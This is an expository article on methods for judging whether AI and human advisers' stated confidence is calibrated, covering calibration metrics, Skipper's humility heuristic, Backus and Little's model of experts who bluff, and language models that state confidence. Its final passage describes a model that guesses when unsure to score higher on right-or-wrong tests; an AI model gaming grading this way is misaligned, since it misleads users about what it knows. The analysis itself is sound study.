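# Methods for evaluating the calibration of stated confidence in AI advice

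## Stated confidence and the two kinds of evidence about it

Stated confidence is the probability that an adviser attaches to its own answer, in numbers or words. A doctor states confidence by saying that a lump is "almost certainly harmless", and so does a chatbot that ends its reply with "90% sure". Meteorologists, psychologists and computer scientists have developed methods for checking such statements against the truth. Most of these methods measure calibration, the agreement between how sure an adviser claims to be and how often it is right. People also judge advisers in a much older way that needs no records, by noticing whether they ever admit to not knowing something. In Plato's *Apology*, Socrates thought himself slightly wiser than a man who claimed knowledge that neither of them had.

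### How advisers state confidence

*The Effects of Gender and Instructions on Calibration* (Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, 1981) begins with the question of whether the Suez Canal or the Panama Canal is longer. Someone who answers "Suez, 75%" makes a claim about both the canals and their own reliability. When there are two possible answers, the percentage should be between 50% and 100%, because anyone who rates their choice below 50% should switch to the other.

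Most advice expresses confidence in words, which evaluators must convert into probabilities before they can compare them with how often the advice is right. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) tested two ways of doing this for language models in *Just Ask for Calibration*. They had each model pick from a fixed list of phrases running from "almost certain" to "almost no chance". One method gave each phrase the probability that 123 respondents to a social media survey had attached to it. The other used the share of answers with that phrase that were correct on a separate set of questions. On school-level science questions, switching from the survey values to the measured ones cut GPT-3.5's calibration error (the average gap between confidence and accuracy) from 0.166 to 0.064. Some apparent miscalibration may therefore come from how evaluators convert phrases into probabilities rather than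 from the model.

An adviser can also hedge or give no answer. "I believe she'll recover, but I may be wrong" is a hedge, which gives an answer with a qualification. "I don't know" is an admission of ignorance, which gives no answer. The philosopher Mattias Skipper (2020) distinguishes the two in *The Humility Heuristic*, and for him the exact wording of an admission doesn't matter ("I couldn't tell you" would also count). Abstention is a broader term for every case in which an adviser is asked for an answer and doesn't give one, whatever the reason. A lawyer who won't comment on a pending case may know the answer, so it would be a mistake to count that silence as an admission of ignorance.

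People who get advice from an AI need to know how reliable its stated confidence is, because it affects what they do next. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) point out in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* that people tend to act on wrong answers that sound sure and double-check right ones that sound hesitant. They compare two models that are both right 90% of the time. If only one model's confidence drops on the answers it gets wrong, its user knows which answers to check, while the other model's user has to check everything or nothing. According to *Learning to Trust* (2026), people rely on advice too much or too little when its reported reliability differs from its actual reliability. They also can't count on noticing the problem unaided. In experiments by Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), reported in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently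 Wrong?*, participants who never learned the correct answers found an always-wrong assistant as persuasive as an always-right one.

### Accuracy, calibration and discrimination

Accuracy is the share of an adviser's answers that are right. Computing it requires verified outcomes, which are independent checks of whether each of the adviser's answers was right.

Calibration also needs verified outcomes, sorted by the confidence that came with each answer. Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips (1976), in *Calibration of Probabilities*, give the standard definition: over the long run, among all the statements to which someone assigns a given probability, the proportion that is true equals that probability. In symbols, let *C* be the stated confidence and let *Z* be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The adviser is calibrated if

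Pr(*Z* = 1 | *C* = *c*) = *c*

for every level *c* that the adviser uses. If only 70% of the answers given at 80% are right, the adviser is overconfident. If 95% of them are right, it is underconfident.

This definition applies to groups of answers. A single false statement made at 70% confidence is almost no evidence that the person is poorly calibrated, since three in ten such statements should be false. Lichtenstein and colleagues give the example of someone who assigns 70% to 10,000 independent statements, only 25 of which are true. In that case, something has gone wrong. They treat a probability as an expression of a state of mind, so there is no correct figure to compare it with. An evaluator can, however, wait for the outcomes and count how many of the statements were true.

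The most accurate advisor is not always the best calibrated. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff showed their volunteers the records of two imaginary people, Paul and Baruch, who each answer 100 questions and get 72 right. Paul's accuracy matches his stated confidence at every level, so he is right on 70% of the answers he gives at 70% confidence and on all of those he gives at 100%. Baruch is right on 60% of the answers he gives at 50% confidence and on only 80% of those he gives at 100%. Paul is therefore better calibrated, although both are equally accurate. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 language models and found that the most accurate was not the best calibrated.

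A person seeking advice would want more than Paul's kind of success. An adviser that says "70%" after every answer and is right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help pick out the wrong answers. It lacks discrimination, the degree to which an adviser's confidence is higher on its right answers than on its wrong ones. One common measure of discrimination is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 means that confidence is no better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones, and 1 means that every right answer has higher confidence than every wrong one.

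Confidence scores can also have good discrimination but poor calibration. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (Servajean and Servajean, 2026) imagines a participant who gives 100% to every right answer and 99% to every wrong one. Discrimination is perfect, but anyone who takes the 99% at face value will be misled. The paper usefully distinguishes poor calibration, which leads the user to misread the score, from a complete lack of discrimination, which leaves the score with no information.

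Poor calibration is the easier of these faults to correct, at least for someone who has verified outcomes. If an adviser's "90%" means 70%, anyone with a long enough record can read it as 70%. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) demonstrates this with four models, whose stated confidence had a calibration error of 0.16 to 0.27. A correction fitted on a separate set of questions reduced the error to between 0.005 and 0.032. Discrimination was already weak before the correction, at 0.53 to 0.60, and this type of correction can't improve it because it changes the numbers but keeps their order.

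Human calibration is a useful benchmark, though it is mostly poor. Of the 71 volunteers who answered 200 general-knowledge questions for Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, all but five were overconfident to some degree, and only six were "pretty well calibrated". Three pages of instructions explaining probability and calibration made no measurable difference, which is evidence against the idea that people simply misunderstand the scale. By contrast, Lichtenstein and colleagues found weather forecasters quite well calibrated. They suspected that years of putting probabilities on daily forecasts had helped, but said the cause was not settled.

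### What can be observed and what must be checked

A patient deciding whether to believe a doctor who is "90% sure" about a treatment can look at two kinds of evidence.

One kind of evidence is the doctor's admissions of ignorance, which a listener can notice during the conversation without any medical knowledge. Skipper is concerned with laypeople, who usually cannot judge an expert's evidence but can hear whether the expert ever says "I don't know". He proposes that an assertion deserves somewhat more trust if the person making it has admitted ignorance about something else, a rule he calls the humility heuristic. This evidence is indirect, because an admission about epilepsy only shows how the doctor talks, and connecting that to the truth of a claim about depression takes an argument.

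The other kind of evidence is the doctor's record of what happened to earlier patients about whom the doctor was equally sure. Verified outcomes are direct evidence, because calibration is defined in terms of them. To get them, somebody must wait for the event or look up the answer, and then decide whether the advice matched it. Tian and colleagues had reference answers for all their questions and still found matching difficult, because a correct reply can be worded differently from the reference. They used GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 to judge whether the two meant the same. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense regard defining a correct answer as an unsolved research problem for open questions with many acceptable answers.

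Verified outcomes also don't cover cases where an adviser says "I don't know," because there is no answer to mark right or wrong. An evaluator can insist on a best guess and grade that, but people rarely insist on one in ordinary life.

### Two advisers and a hundred questions

A small invented example makes the difference concrete. Two advisers each face the same 100 yes/no questions.

| | Adviser A | Adviser B |
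|---|---|---|
| Says "I don't know" | 30 questions | none |
| Answers at 90% confidence | 70 questions, 49 right | 50 questions, 45 right |
| Answers at 60% confidence | none | 50 questions, 30 right |
| Right answers in total | 49 | 75 |

Someone who watches the session without an answer key sees A admit ignorance thirty times and B not once. A therefore looks more careful, and the observer would naturally trust A's "90%" more than B's.

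The answer key reverses this. A stated 90% confidence in all 70 of its answers but got only 49 right, or 70%, so it was overconfident by 20 percentage points across the questions it chose to answer. B was right on 45 of 50 answers at 90% and 30 of 50 at 60%, so it was perfectly calibrated. B's confidence also discriminates between right and wrong answers, since 20 of its 25 wrong answers were given at 60%. A's confidence doesn't, because it was the same for every answer.

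A's thirty admissions may have been well placed. If A could only have guessed on those questions, then the admissions correctly marked some limits of its knowledge, and its mistake was in how it described the rest. The table can't settle this, because A gave no answers to those questions that could be checked.

It would also be wrong to call B immodest, since it expressed doubt about half the questions, more than A did. On a yes/no question 50% is pure guessing, so "60%" is not far from "I don't know". But B used numbers where A declined to answer, and a count of admissions misses doubt expressed as a number. The example shows that a humble manner and good calibration are separate properties. It doesn't show that such counts usually mislead, because it was built so that this one would.

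### When the adviser is a language model

All of this also applies to language models, but some differences affect what the evidence means. A model produces its stated confidence the same way as the rest of its reply, by generating text. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) argues that the model has learned how people express confidence, which is not the same as learning how often they are right. Researchers can also estimate a model's confidence from the probabilities it assigns to possible words. *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models* (Steyvers and Peters, 2025) reports that these estimates usually separate correct answers from incorrect ones better than the stated figure does, but the person asking for advice ordinarily sees only the text. The stated figure may also have little to do with what the model represents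 internally. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the models it examined encode well-calibrated information about their accuracy along one direction in their internal activity, while their stated confidence follows another direction almost at right angles to it.

Training and prompting both affect the confidence a model states. Steyvers and Peters suggest that models seldom express uncertainty partly because developers tune them towards replies that people prefer, and people tend to rate replies lower when they sound unsure. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) examined three small open models in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*. Fewer than 5% of responses stated a confidence below 50%, and the figures clustered at a few high values for both wrong and right answers. When the model is asked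 for its confidence can matter just as much. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) reports that on mathematics problems, Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed no discrimination (0.500) when asked before solving the problem, but 0.791 when asked afterwards. The gain was modest for factual recall. A calibration result therefore describes a model under a particular prompt.

Models are far easier to study than people in one respect, because they can answer as many questions as a researcher asks. Servajean and Servajean ran at least 10,000 trials per task on each of three models, while Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's volunteers each answered 200 questions. Each model trial still needed a known correct answer.

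## What an admission of ignorance shows about an adviser

Skipper's argument for the humility heuristic combines a theorem of probability with an assumption about what people are like, and the assumption is more open to doubt.

### The claim

Let *p* be the claim that the listener wants to know about, and *q* some other claim. Write *T* for "the adviser asserts *p*" and *H* for "the adviser admits not knowing whether *q* is true". The heuristic is then

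Pr(*p* | *T* & *H*) > Pr(*p* | *T*)

In words, the listener should be more confident of *p* after hearing the assertion and the admission than after hearing the assertion alone. These probabilities are a rational listener's degrees of belief, given everything they already know about the adviser. Equivalently, if two advisers both assert *p*, the listener should put more trust in the one who admitted ignorance about *q* than in the one who didn't.

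The claim ranks two probabilities without giving the difference between them, so a rise from 80% to 80.1% would satisfy it. The assertion also doesn't have to be good evidence by itself. Skipper constructs a case in which the assertion and the admission each leave *p* at 50% on their own but together make *p* certain.

Once a listener has heard one admission of ignorance, it becomes part of what they know about the adviser, and the next admission should raise their trust again. Skipper concedes that someone who answers every question with "I don't know" would ordinarily seem timid rather than humble, but for his purposes they count as very humble. He presents the inequality as a rule of thumb, so he aims to show that it holds in most ordinary situations.

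### Three conditions and a proof

Skipper proves that the inequality holds whenever these three conditions do:

- C1: Pr(*T* | not-*p* & *H*) < Pr(*T* | not-*p*). If *p* is false, an adviser who has admitted ignorance about *q* is less likely to assert *p*.
- C2: Pr(*p* | *H*) ≥ Pr(*p*). The admission is not in itself evidence against *p*.
- C3: Pr(*T* | *H*) ≥ Pr(*T*). The admission does not make the adviser less likely to assert *p*.

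The proof compares the chance that *p* is false before and after the admission. For a listener who has heard only the assertion, Bayes' theorem gives

Pr(not-*p* | *T*) = Pr(*T* | not-*p*) × Pr(not-*p*) / Pr(*T*)

For a listener who has also heard the admission, it gives

Pr(not-*p* | *T* & *H*) = Pr(*T* | not-*p* & *H*) × Pr(not-*p* | *H*) / Pr(*T* | *H*)

The two right-hand sides match term by term. C1 makes the leading term smaller after the admission. C2 means that *p* is at least as probable as before, so the term for not-*p* is no larger. C3 means that the divisor is no smaller. The whole fraction is therefore smaller, so an assertion of *p* is less likely to be false when an admission accompanies it. Skipper's appendix uses the same ingredients in seven lines of rearrangement. (Anyone checking the penultimate draft should know that line 6 lacks a division sign.)

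C2 and C3 rule out cases in which the admission carries special information. Suppose somebody would have told your friend the new company's name if a merger had gone through. Then the fact that your friend doesn't know the name is evidence that there was no merger, which violates C2. Most admissions carry no such information. In one of Skipper's examples, a colleague doesn't know whether the Lakers beat the Celtics last night, which has no bearing on whether Paris is the capital of France.

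When an admission has no bearing on *p*, or on whether the adviser will assert it, C2 and C3 hold as equalities. Skipper shows that the heuristic is then accurate exactly when C1 is true. C1 is the only condition that rests on a view about character, namely that people who admit ignorance make fewer false assertions.

### The press conference, and some exceptions

Skipper supports C1 with the example of a reporter who asks a foreign minister whether Country X possesses weapons of mass destruction and whether policy Y would have effect Z. The minister replies that the government doesn't know enough to answer the first question, and says "yes" to the second. A minister who was lying, or who didn't care about the truth, could easily have given a firm answer to both. Her admission makes it a little less likely that she is that sort of minister, and so a little less likely that she would have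 said "yes" about the policy if the truth were "no".

The minister might be lying when she says she doesn't know about the weapons. Skipper answers that this would be a lie about her own knowledge rather than a false claim about weapons, and he doubts that it would undermine C1 in most ordinary cases. This reply is not very convincing, because a minister who pretends not to know is willing to mislead reporters, which is a reason to trust her answer about the policy less.

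He grants several exceptions. Sometimes a person has no choice but to admit ignorance, like a pupil whose French teacher asks what a sentence means. The pupil can't bluff, so the admission doesn't show whether he would bluff if he could. People also lie selectively. A friend who prides himself on knowing about 19th-century technology may admit that he can't name the president of Switzerland but still make up an answer about who invented the light bulb.

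Another exception arises when your friend says that Paris is the capital of France but admits to not knowing the capital of Italy. You would expect anyone who knows France's capital to know Italy's, so the combination suggests that your friend is confused or insincere. The admission makes it less likely that your friend would name Paris, which violates C3, and it should lower your trust in the answer about France.

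### An invented case where the heuristic works

All the figures in the next two cases are invented, and neither case is Skipper's. In both, *p* is as likely to be true as false, and the adviser is equally likely to be of either of two types. An adviser knows a share *k* of all answers and gives those correctly. Of the remaining questions, the adviser admits ignorance on a share *a* and guesses on the others by tossing a coin. For advisers of a given type, knowing one answer has no bearing on knowing another. The chances are then:

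- admitting ignorance: (1 − *k*) × *a*
- saying "yes" when *p* is false: (1 − *k*) × (1 − *a*) / 2
- saying "yes" when *p* is true: *k* + (1 − *k*) × (1 − *a*) / 2

Suppose every adviser knows the answers to 70% of questions. Candid advisers admit ignorance on all of the other 30%, while bluffers admit it on a third of those and guess on the rest.

| | Candid adviser | Bluffer |
|---|---|---|
| Admits ignorance | 0.30 | 0.10 |
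| Says "yes" when *p* is true | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Says "yes" when *p* is false | 0 | 0.10 |

Before the adviser admits any ignorance, the listener averages the two columns. The chance of a "yes" is 0.75 if *p* is true and 0.05 if it is false, so a "yes" is right with probability 0.75 / (0.75 + 0.05), or 93.8%.

Now the adviser admits ignorance about *q*. A candid adviser is three times as likely as a bluffer to do so, so the probability that the adviser is candid rises from 1/2 to 3/4. The probability of a "yes" becomes ¾ × 0.70 + ¼ × 0.80 = 0.725 if *p* is true, and ¼ × 0.10 = 0.025 if it is false. A "yes" is therefore right with probability 0.725 / (0.725 + 0.025), or 96.7%. A second admission, about another question, would raise this to 98.6%.

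The heuristic works here even though C3 fails. Candid advisers assert less, so the admission lowers the overall chance of a "yes" from 0.40 to 0.375. Skipper grants in a footnote that an admission may well indicate a reluctance to assert anything, true or false, but he argues that this doesn't undermine the heuristic unless it also makes an assertion more likely to be false. The figures here are consistent with that, since the chance of a false "yes" halves while the chance of any "yes" falls by only about 6%. As long as the admission has no bearing on *p* itself, the heuristic holds exactly when false assertions fall by a larger proportion than assertions in general.

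### An invented case where it fails

Now suppose advisers are equally candid but differ in how much they know. Good advisers know 90% of answers and poor ones know 50%. When they don't know an answer, both admit it half the time and guess the rest of the time.

| | Good adviser | Poor adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Admits ignorance | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| Says "yes" when *p* is true | 0.925 | 0.625 |
| Says "yes" when *p* is false | 0.025 | 0.125 |

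Before any admission of ignorance, the average chance of a "yes" is 0.775 if *p* is true and 0.075 if it is false, so a "yes" is right with probability 0.775 / 0.85, or 91.2%. A poor adviser is five times as likely as a good one to admit ignorance, so an admission lowers the probability that this adviser is good from 1/2 to 1/6. The chance of a "yes" is then 0.675 if *p* is true and 0.108 if it is false, and the probability that a "yes" is right falls five percentage points to 0.675 / 0.783, or 86.2%.

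C1 fails in this case because the chance of a false "yes" has risen from 0.075 to 0.108. Yet the case has none of the features of Skipper's exceptions: nobody lies selectively, nobody has to admit ignorance, and *p* and *q* may be as unrelated as basketball and geography. The listener has only learned that this adviser probably knows less than most.

An admission of ignorance thus suggests that the adviser is candid, which is a reason to trust them more, and that they are ignorant, which is a reason to trust them less. Which reason is stronger depends on whether the advisers the listener might have met differ more in candour or in knowledge. Skipper argues for C1 by comparing people who admit ignorance with people who don't, "other things being equal", but the two groups may not be equally knowledgeable. Doctors in one specialty have had similar training, so an admission from one of them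 may reveal more about candour than about knowledge. Strangers on an internet forum vary widely in what they know, so an admission from one of them could easily be a reason to trust them less.

Some evidence suggests that humble people don't simply know less. The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, describes research in which greater intellectual humility went with more reflective thinking, more curiosity and more enjoyment of hard problems. But these are correlations with a general trait, so they can't show what a listener should conclude from a single "I don't know".

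### Does the subject matter?

Skipper argues that an admission of ignorance about one subject gives some reason to trust a person's claims about another, even though people can be trustworthy about cosmology and unreliable about child development. If a physics professor admits not knowing whether the universe is flat or curved, her admission is a weak sign that she dislikes making false assertions, including ones about child development. Skipper accepts that the gain in trust may be tiny, but the heuristic is ordinal and needs only some gain. He also suggests that the similarity of the two subjects would matter in estimating the size of the gain.

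The reply succeeds if candour is a general trait, but it overlooks that when two subjects are similar, ignorance of one is also stronger evidence of ignorance of the other. If your friend can't name the capital of Italy, that casts doubt on their knowledge of other capitals, whereas the professor's admission about the shape of the universe hardly bears on her knowledge of children. So the heuristic may be safer between distant subjects, though the gain in trust would be smaller.

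Listeners may reason differently. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026) summarises research on whom children believe, and reports that they generalise incompetence across domains more readily than expertise. If adults judge advisers similarly, an admission of ignorance could somewhat reduce their trust in the professor even on unrelated subjects. Their reaction wouldn't show that the professor was less reliable on those subjects. The summary also mentions research by Davoodi and Lombrozo in which the same admission of expert ignorance affected scientific and religious beliefs differently.

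Skipper suspects that many of his readers will find the heuristic intuitively plausible, but the wider public may not. Scientific American's *How Humility Can Restore Trust in Expertise* reports that only a small portion of respondents across several datasets connected expertise with intellectual humility, although one Twitter user called admitting that one doesn't know something a tell-tale sign of an expert.

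### Hedges

According to Skipper, the heuristic doesn't apply to "I suspect he committed the crime, but I don't know for sure", because *T* stands for asserting *p* without qualification and "I suspect" is a weaker commitment. If the sentence were, as it appears, both an assertion and an admission of ignorance about the same claim, a listener following the heuristic would trust a hedge more than a flat statement, which is clearly wrong.

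This avoids a large class of counterexamples, but it also means the heuristic applies to many fewer cases. A doctor who puts the chance of recovery at 80% hasn't flatly asserted that the patient will recover, so we can't use the heuristic to judge how far to trust her.

### Using humility to gain trust

An adviser who knows that people reward humility can fake it. Skipper imagines a corrupt politician who wants to help the oil industry. The politician admits ignorance about how free education affects public health so that voters will believe what he tells them about fossil fuels and the climate.

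Voters who suspect the trick have no reason to take the admission as a sign of honesty, so C1 no longer holds for them, while those who don't suspect it have no obvious defence. Skipper accepts that this counts against using the heuristic but thinks that giving it up would be an overreaction, since dishonest people can exploit other useful rules too. For example, it is reasonable to trust an expert whom other experts praise, even though a fraud could bribe those experts.

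The comparison overstates how reliable the heuristic is. Bribing a group of experts takes money and risks exposure, whereas an adviser loses almost nothing by admitting ignorance about something that doesn't matter to them. In the first invented case, if bluffers learn to admit ignorance about unimportant questions as often as candid advisers do, such an admission no longer separates the two types, and trust in a "yes" stays at 93.8%. If bluffers admit ignorance more often than candid advisers, the admission becomes a reason for suspicion. A careful listener should therefore give more weight to an admission when the adviser loses something by making it, as when a surgeon admits that she doesn't know whether the operation she sells would help.

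*The effect of seeing scientists as intellectually humble on trust in scientists* (Koetke, Schumann and colleagues, 2024) gives some indication of how much trust a manipulator could gain by admitting ignorance. It describes an experiment in which 317 people read an article about a fictional researcher studying treatments for long COVID. In one version, a colleague said she was "not afraid to admit when she doesn't yet know something". In another, the colleague said she was not afraid to assert what she knew, and a control version had no such cues. Average trustworthiness ratings were 6.43 for the humble description, 5.62 for the arrogant one and 6.17 for the control. The difference between the humble description and the control was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.078), although a Bayesian analysis gave some evidence that it was real.

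Belief in her findings followed a different pattern, averaging 4.85 after the humble description, 4.45 after the arrogant one and 5.00 after the control. Koetke and colleagues infer that appearing arrogant may be especially harmful. The result suggests that a show of humility helps a manipulator who would otherwise look arrogant but adds little for one who already makes a neutral impression. The experiment measured how trustworthy the researcher seemed, but she was invented, so she had no record of right and wrong answers to compare with those impressions.

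People may display humility without any plan to deceive. In *Intellectual Humility as a Cognitive Filter for AI-Generated Health Misinformation*, a 2026 paper about university students, participants described themselves as very open to other views, yet 60% preferred evidence that confirmed what they already believed. The paper suggests that this may be strategic, because appearing open protects a person's reputation as cooperative while letting them keep their beliefs. The sample was too narrow to establish how common this is, and strategy is only one possible explanation for the gap between what participants claimed and what they preferred. But a listener who hears only the claim of humility can't detect that gap.

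### Choosing between experts

Skipper applies the heuristic to two doctors who disagree about whether cannabis is an effective treatment for depression. Doctor A once admitted not knowing how music therapy affects epilepsy, while the patient has never heard Doctor B admit to not knowing something. According to the heuristic, this gives the patient a reason to side with Doctor A. Skipper adds that other evidence may outweigh it, such as a better track record for Doctor B, so he doesn't offer the heuristic as an alternative to verified outcomes.

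He also recommends it for spotting experts who stray outside their field. Linus Pauling won a Nobel Prize for chemistry and later claimed that huge doses of vitamin C could treat cancer. An expert who has declined to comment on subjects outside their field deserves a little more trust the next time they speak. Here the admission is also some evidence about competence, because it suggests that the expert knows where their competence ends.

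These suggestions belong to a debate that began when the philosopher Alvin Goldman asked which signs a novice can use to choose between experts. *Knowledge about skepticism* (2026) accepts that people use such signs appropriately but doubts that they give a novice knowledge in the way Goldman wanted. On its account, the signs extend trust but can't replace it. The same doubt seems to apply to the heuristic, since a listener who counts an "I don't know" in an adviser's favour already trusts the adviser to be sincere about not knowing.

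The heuristic itself has drawn little visible debate. PhilArchive, a repository of philosophy papers, lists no works that cite Skipper's article. Its list can't be complete, because the Social Epistemology Review and Reply Collective, a website for replies to journal articles, has a piece that discusses the heuristic. The same site has an exchange about whether novices can identify trustworthy experts at all, in which the philosopher Johnny Brennan agrees with two critics that his already reserved optimism needed further tempering.

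### No size and no test of a number

A patient who hears "I'm 90% sure" wants to know whether 90% is the right figure, but can't find out from the heuristic. In the earlier example, Adviser A's thirty admissions of ignorance could have given a listener some reason to believe its answers, but they couldn't have shown that its stated confidence of 90% should be read as 70%.

The heuristic also gives no effect size. The rise from 93.8% to 96.7% depended on assumptions about how much advisers know and how often they bluff. Replacing those assumptions with facts would require verified outcomes, to show how often real advisers are wrong when they answer. Verified outcomes are also needed to establish the direction of the effect whenever advisers may differ in knowledge as well as candour. A listener can apply the heuristic without checking any answers, but somebody has to check some to find out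 whether it works for a particular group of advisers.

### When the adviser has learned to say "I don't know"

Skipper writes about people, and his case for C1 depends on what an admission reveals about character. Language models also say "I don't know", and developers can train them to say it. C1 itself requires only that an adviser who admits ignorance be less likely to make a false assertion, whether or not the adviser has a character or motives. Whether a model's admission is evidence of this depends on how the model came to make it.

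If a developer trains a model to reply "I don't know" to every question about tomorrow's share prices, the model resembles the pupil in the French lesson. It will admit ignorance about share prices however often it invents drug doses, so C1 fails, and the admission should not change how much the user trusts what it says about drugs.

A developer could instead reward the model for admitting ignorance on thousands of varied questions that it would otherwise have got wrong. If that habit carries over to unfamiliar questions, the model will make fewer false assertions in general, and C1 may well hold. The user sees the same admission in both cases, so to tell the two kinds of training apart, somebody has to test the model on new questions with known answers and check whether it admits ignorance where it would otherwise have been wrong.

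Even when an adviser is generally candid, a single admission of ignorance may not be informative. When a stranger says "I don't know", the listener learns something about what sort of person the stranger is. A user of a familiar model learns less from the same words, because the model behaves much the same way for everyone under the same prompt. In the first invented case, a listener who already knew that the adviser was a bluffer would believe a "yes" with probability 0.80 / 0.90, or 88.9%, and no number of admissions should change that figure. An admission can still be informative about an unfamiliar model or a new version. But if researchers have tested a model on thousands of questions, their results are much better evidence of its candour than one "I don't know" in a conversation.

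## Why advisers guess instead of admitting ignorance

How often an adviser says "I don't know" depends partly on the consequences of admitting it. Backus and Little's 2018 working paper *I Don't Know* opens with a story about Daryl Morey, who later became a basketball executive. Interviewers at the consulting firm McKinsey told him he wasn't certain enough in his opinions. He said that was because he wasn't certain, and they replied that clients paid half a million dollars a year, so he had to be sure. If a consultant under that pressure never admits ignorance, a client can infer very little about what the consultant knows, because the silence reflects the firm's incentives.

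### Experts who want to look competent

*I Don't Know* (Backus and Little, 2020) presents a mathematical model of this problem. The head of an environmental agency must decide how strictly to regulate a chemical, and she asks an expert whether it is harmful. A competent expert learns the answer from the scientific literature if it contains one, and otherwise learns that nobody knows. An incompetent expert learns nothing, not even whether the question has an answer. The expert knows whether he is competent, but the agency head doesn't.

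The expert replies "harmful", "harmless" or "I don't know". The agency head sets the regulation, may later check something about the reply, and then judges how likely the expert is to be competent. The expert cares mainly about that judgement.

Suppose 80 of every 100 experts are competent, 40% of questions are answerable, and the chemical is as likely to be harmful as not. Then 32 experts know the answer. The other 68 don't, because 48 are competent but face an unanswerable question and 20 are incompetent.

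If all 68 advisers who don't know the answer admit it, the agency head can act firmly on every firm answer and choose a moderate regulation otherwise. If they guess instead, she hears 100 firm answers, of which only 66 are right, and has to discount them all. A policy's score, from 0 to 1, is 1 minus its squared distance from the ideal regulation. The average score is 0.83 when the advisers are honest and 0.78 when they guess. Backus and Little prove that honesty always gives the best decisions.

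### Why checking the answer may not stop the guessing

Honesty can't last if no one checks what advisers say, because anyone who says "harmful" looks like one of the 32 who know and risks nothing.

Experts may still guess even if later studies will reveal whether the chemical was harmful. To see why, we can assume that every expert has been honest so far and ask whether one who doesn't know would gain by guessing.

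1. If he says "I don't know", he is one of 68 experts without an answer, 48 of whom are competent. The agency head puts the chance that he is competent at 48/68, or 71%.
2. If he guesses and is right, which happens half the time, he looks like one of the 32 who knew. She is then certain that he is competent.
3. If he guesses and is wrong, she realises that he was guessing. But a competent expert facing an unanswerable question has the same odds as an incompetent one, and the same reasons to guess. The mistake doesn't show which he is, so she again puts the chance at 71%.
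4. Guessing therefore gives him an average of ½ × 100% + ½ × 71%, or 85%, against 71% for the admission.

Guessing leaves him no worse off than an admission if he is wrong and much better off if he is right, so all 68 will guess. The same holds for other numbers. Let *g* be the share of experts who are competent, *e* the share of questions that are answerable, and *m* the chance that the likelier answer is right. An admission earns a reputation of *r* = *g*(1 − *e*) / (1 − *ge*), while a guess earns at least *m* + (1 − *m*)*r*, which is always more.

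Step 3 is the most doubtful because it relies on a technical restriction that Backus and Little call Markov sequential equilibrium. Under this restriction, experts with identical incentives must behave identically, and the agency head's beliefs must allow for that. Without it, she could treat every wrong answer as proof of incompetence. A guess would then earn the expert only 50% on average, so he would do better to admit his ignorance and get the 71%. Backus and Little acknowledge this in an appendix, where they show that honesty is still possible whenever *r* is at least *m*. They reject the harsher belief because she would have no good reason to hold it once a mistake had occurred.

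That point is fair for a perfectly reasonable observer, but real employers may be less reasonable, and an expert who thinks one mistake will end his career has a strong motive to say "I don't know". An expert who cares enough about regulating the chemical well will also admit ignorance, because a bluff leads to worse regulation. So the result shows that checking predictions can fail to prevent bluffing when observers are fair-minded and experts care mostly about their reputations, not that checking is useless in general.

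### Checking whether the question had an answer

Backus and Little propose checking whether the question could be answered. For example, the agency head might never learn whether the chemical was harmful but still learn, perhaps from a reviewer, whether the literature could have settled it.

A competent expert who found no answer knows the reviewer will confirm that the question can't be answered. Admitting ignorance therefore keeps his reputation at its initial 80%, while a guess would expose him as claiming knowledge he couldn't have.

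The incompetent expert must choose without knowing whether the question is answerable, and there is a 40% chance that it is. If he admits ignorance, he is exposed as incompetent when the question is answerable and looks like everybody else when it isn't, so his expected reputation is 0.6 × 80%, or 48%. If he guesses, he looks fully competent when the question is answerable and incompetent when it isn't, so his expected reputation is only 40%, and he therefore admits ignorance too.

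| Reputation that the expert can expect | Says "I don't know" | Guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Either kind of uninformed expert, if she checks the answer | 71% | 85% |
| Competent expert, if she checks the question | 80% | 0% |
| Incompetent expert, if she checks the question | 48% | 40% |

Here the agency head can reasonably conclude that an expert she catches guessing is incompetent, because only an incompetent expert had anything to gain from guessing. The argument also works only if experts care at least slightly about the policy, because otherwise those who know the answer have no reason to report it truthfully.

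Complete honesty requires (1 − *e*)*g* ≥ *e*, or equivalently *e* ≤ *g* / (1 + *g*), where *g* is the share of experts who are competent and *e* is the share of questions that are answerable. If 80% of experts are competent, at most 44% of questions can be answerable. When half are answerable, incompetent experts admit ignorance only half the time, and when more than 56% are answerable, they always guess.

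How an admission of ignorance reflects on an expert depends on how many of the questions are answerable. When 40% are, everyone is honest, and an "I don't know" lowers the chance that the expert is competent from 80% to 71%. When 60% are, only competent experts ever say it, so an admission proves competence and a firm answer lowers the chance to 71%. To tell which case applies, an outsider needs to know how often the questions have answers and who will check them. Backus and Little suggest that academic conferences resemble the first case, since most of the experts are good and most of the questions are hard, while routine work in bureaucracies and companies resembles the second.

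Practical ways to check whether a question is answerable include peer review and asking another expert how solid the evidence is. In an earlier version of their paper, Backus and Little recommend that organisations with difficult questions have experts managed by other experts. But the checkers also have reputations to protect, and many questions fall between answerable and unanswerable. A forecaster may reasonably give a candidate a 60% chance in a close election. Experts in the model can't give that kind of answer, so the model explains why people bluff but not when to believe a percentage.

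### Language models and right-or-wrong grading

Developers create a similar incentive when they choose between language models by test scores. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) compares a model to a student in an exam that gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. In the paper's hypothetical example, Model A always signals its uncertainty correctly, while Model B is similar but guesses whenever it is unsure, and so gets the higher score.

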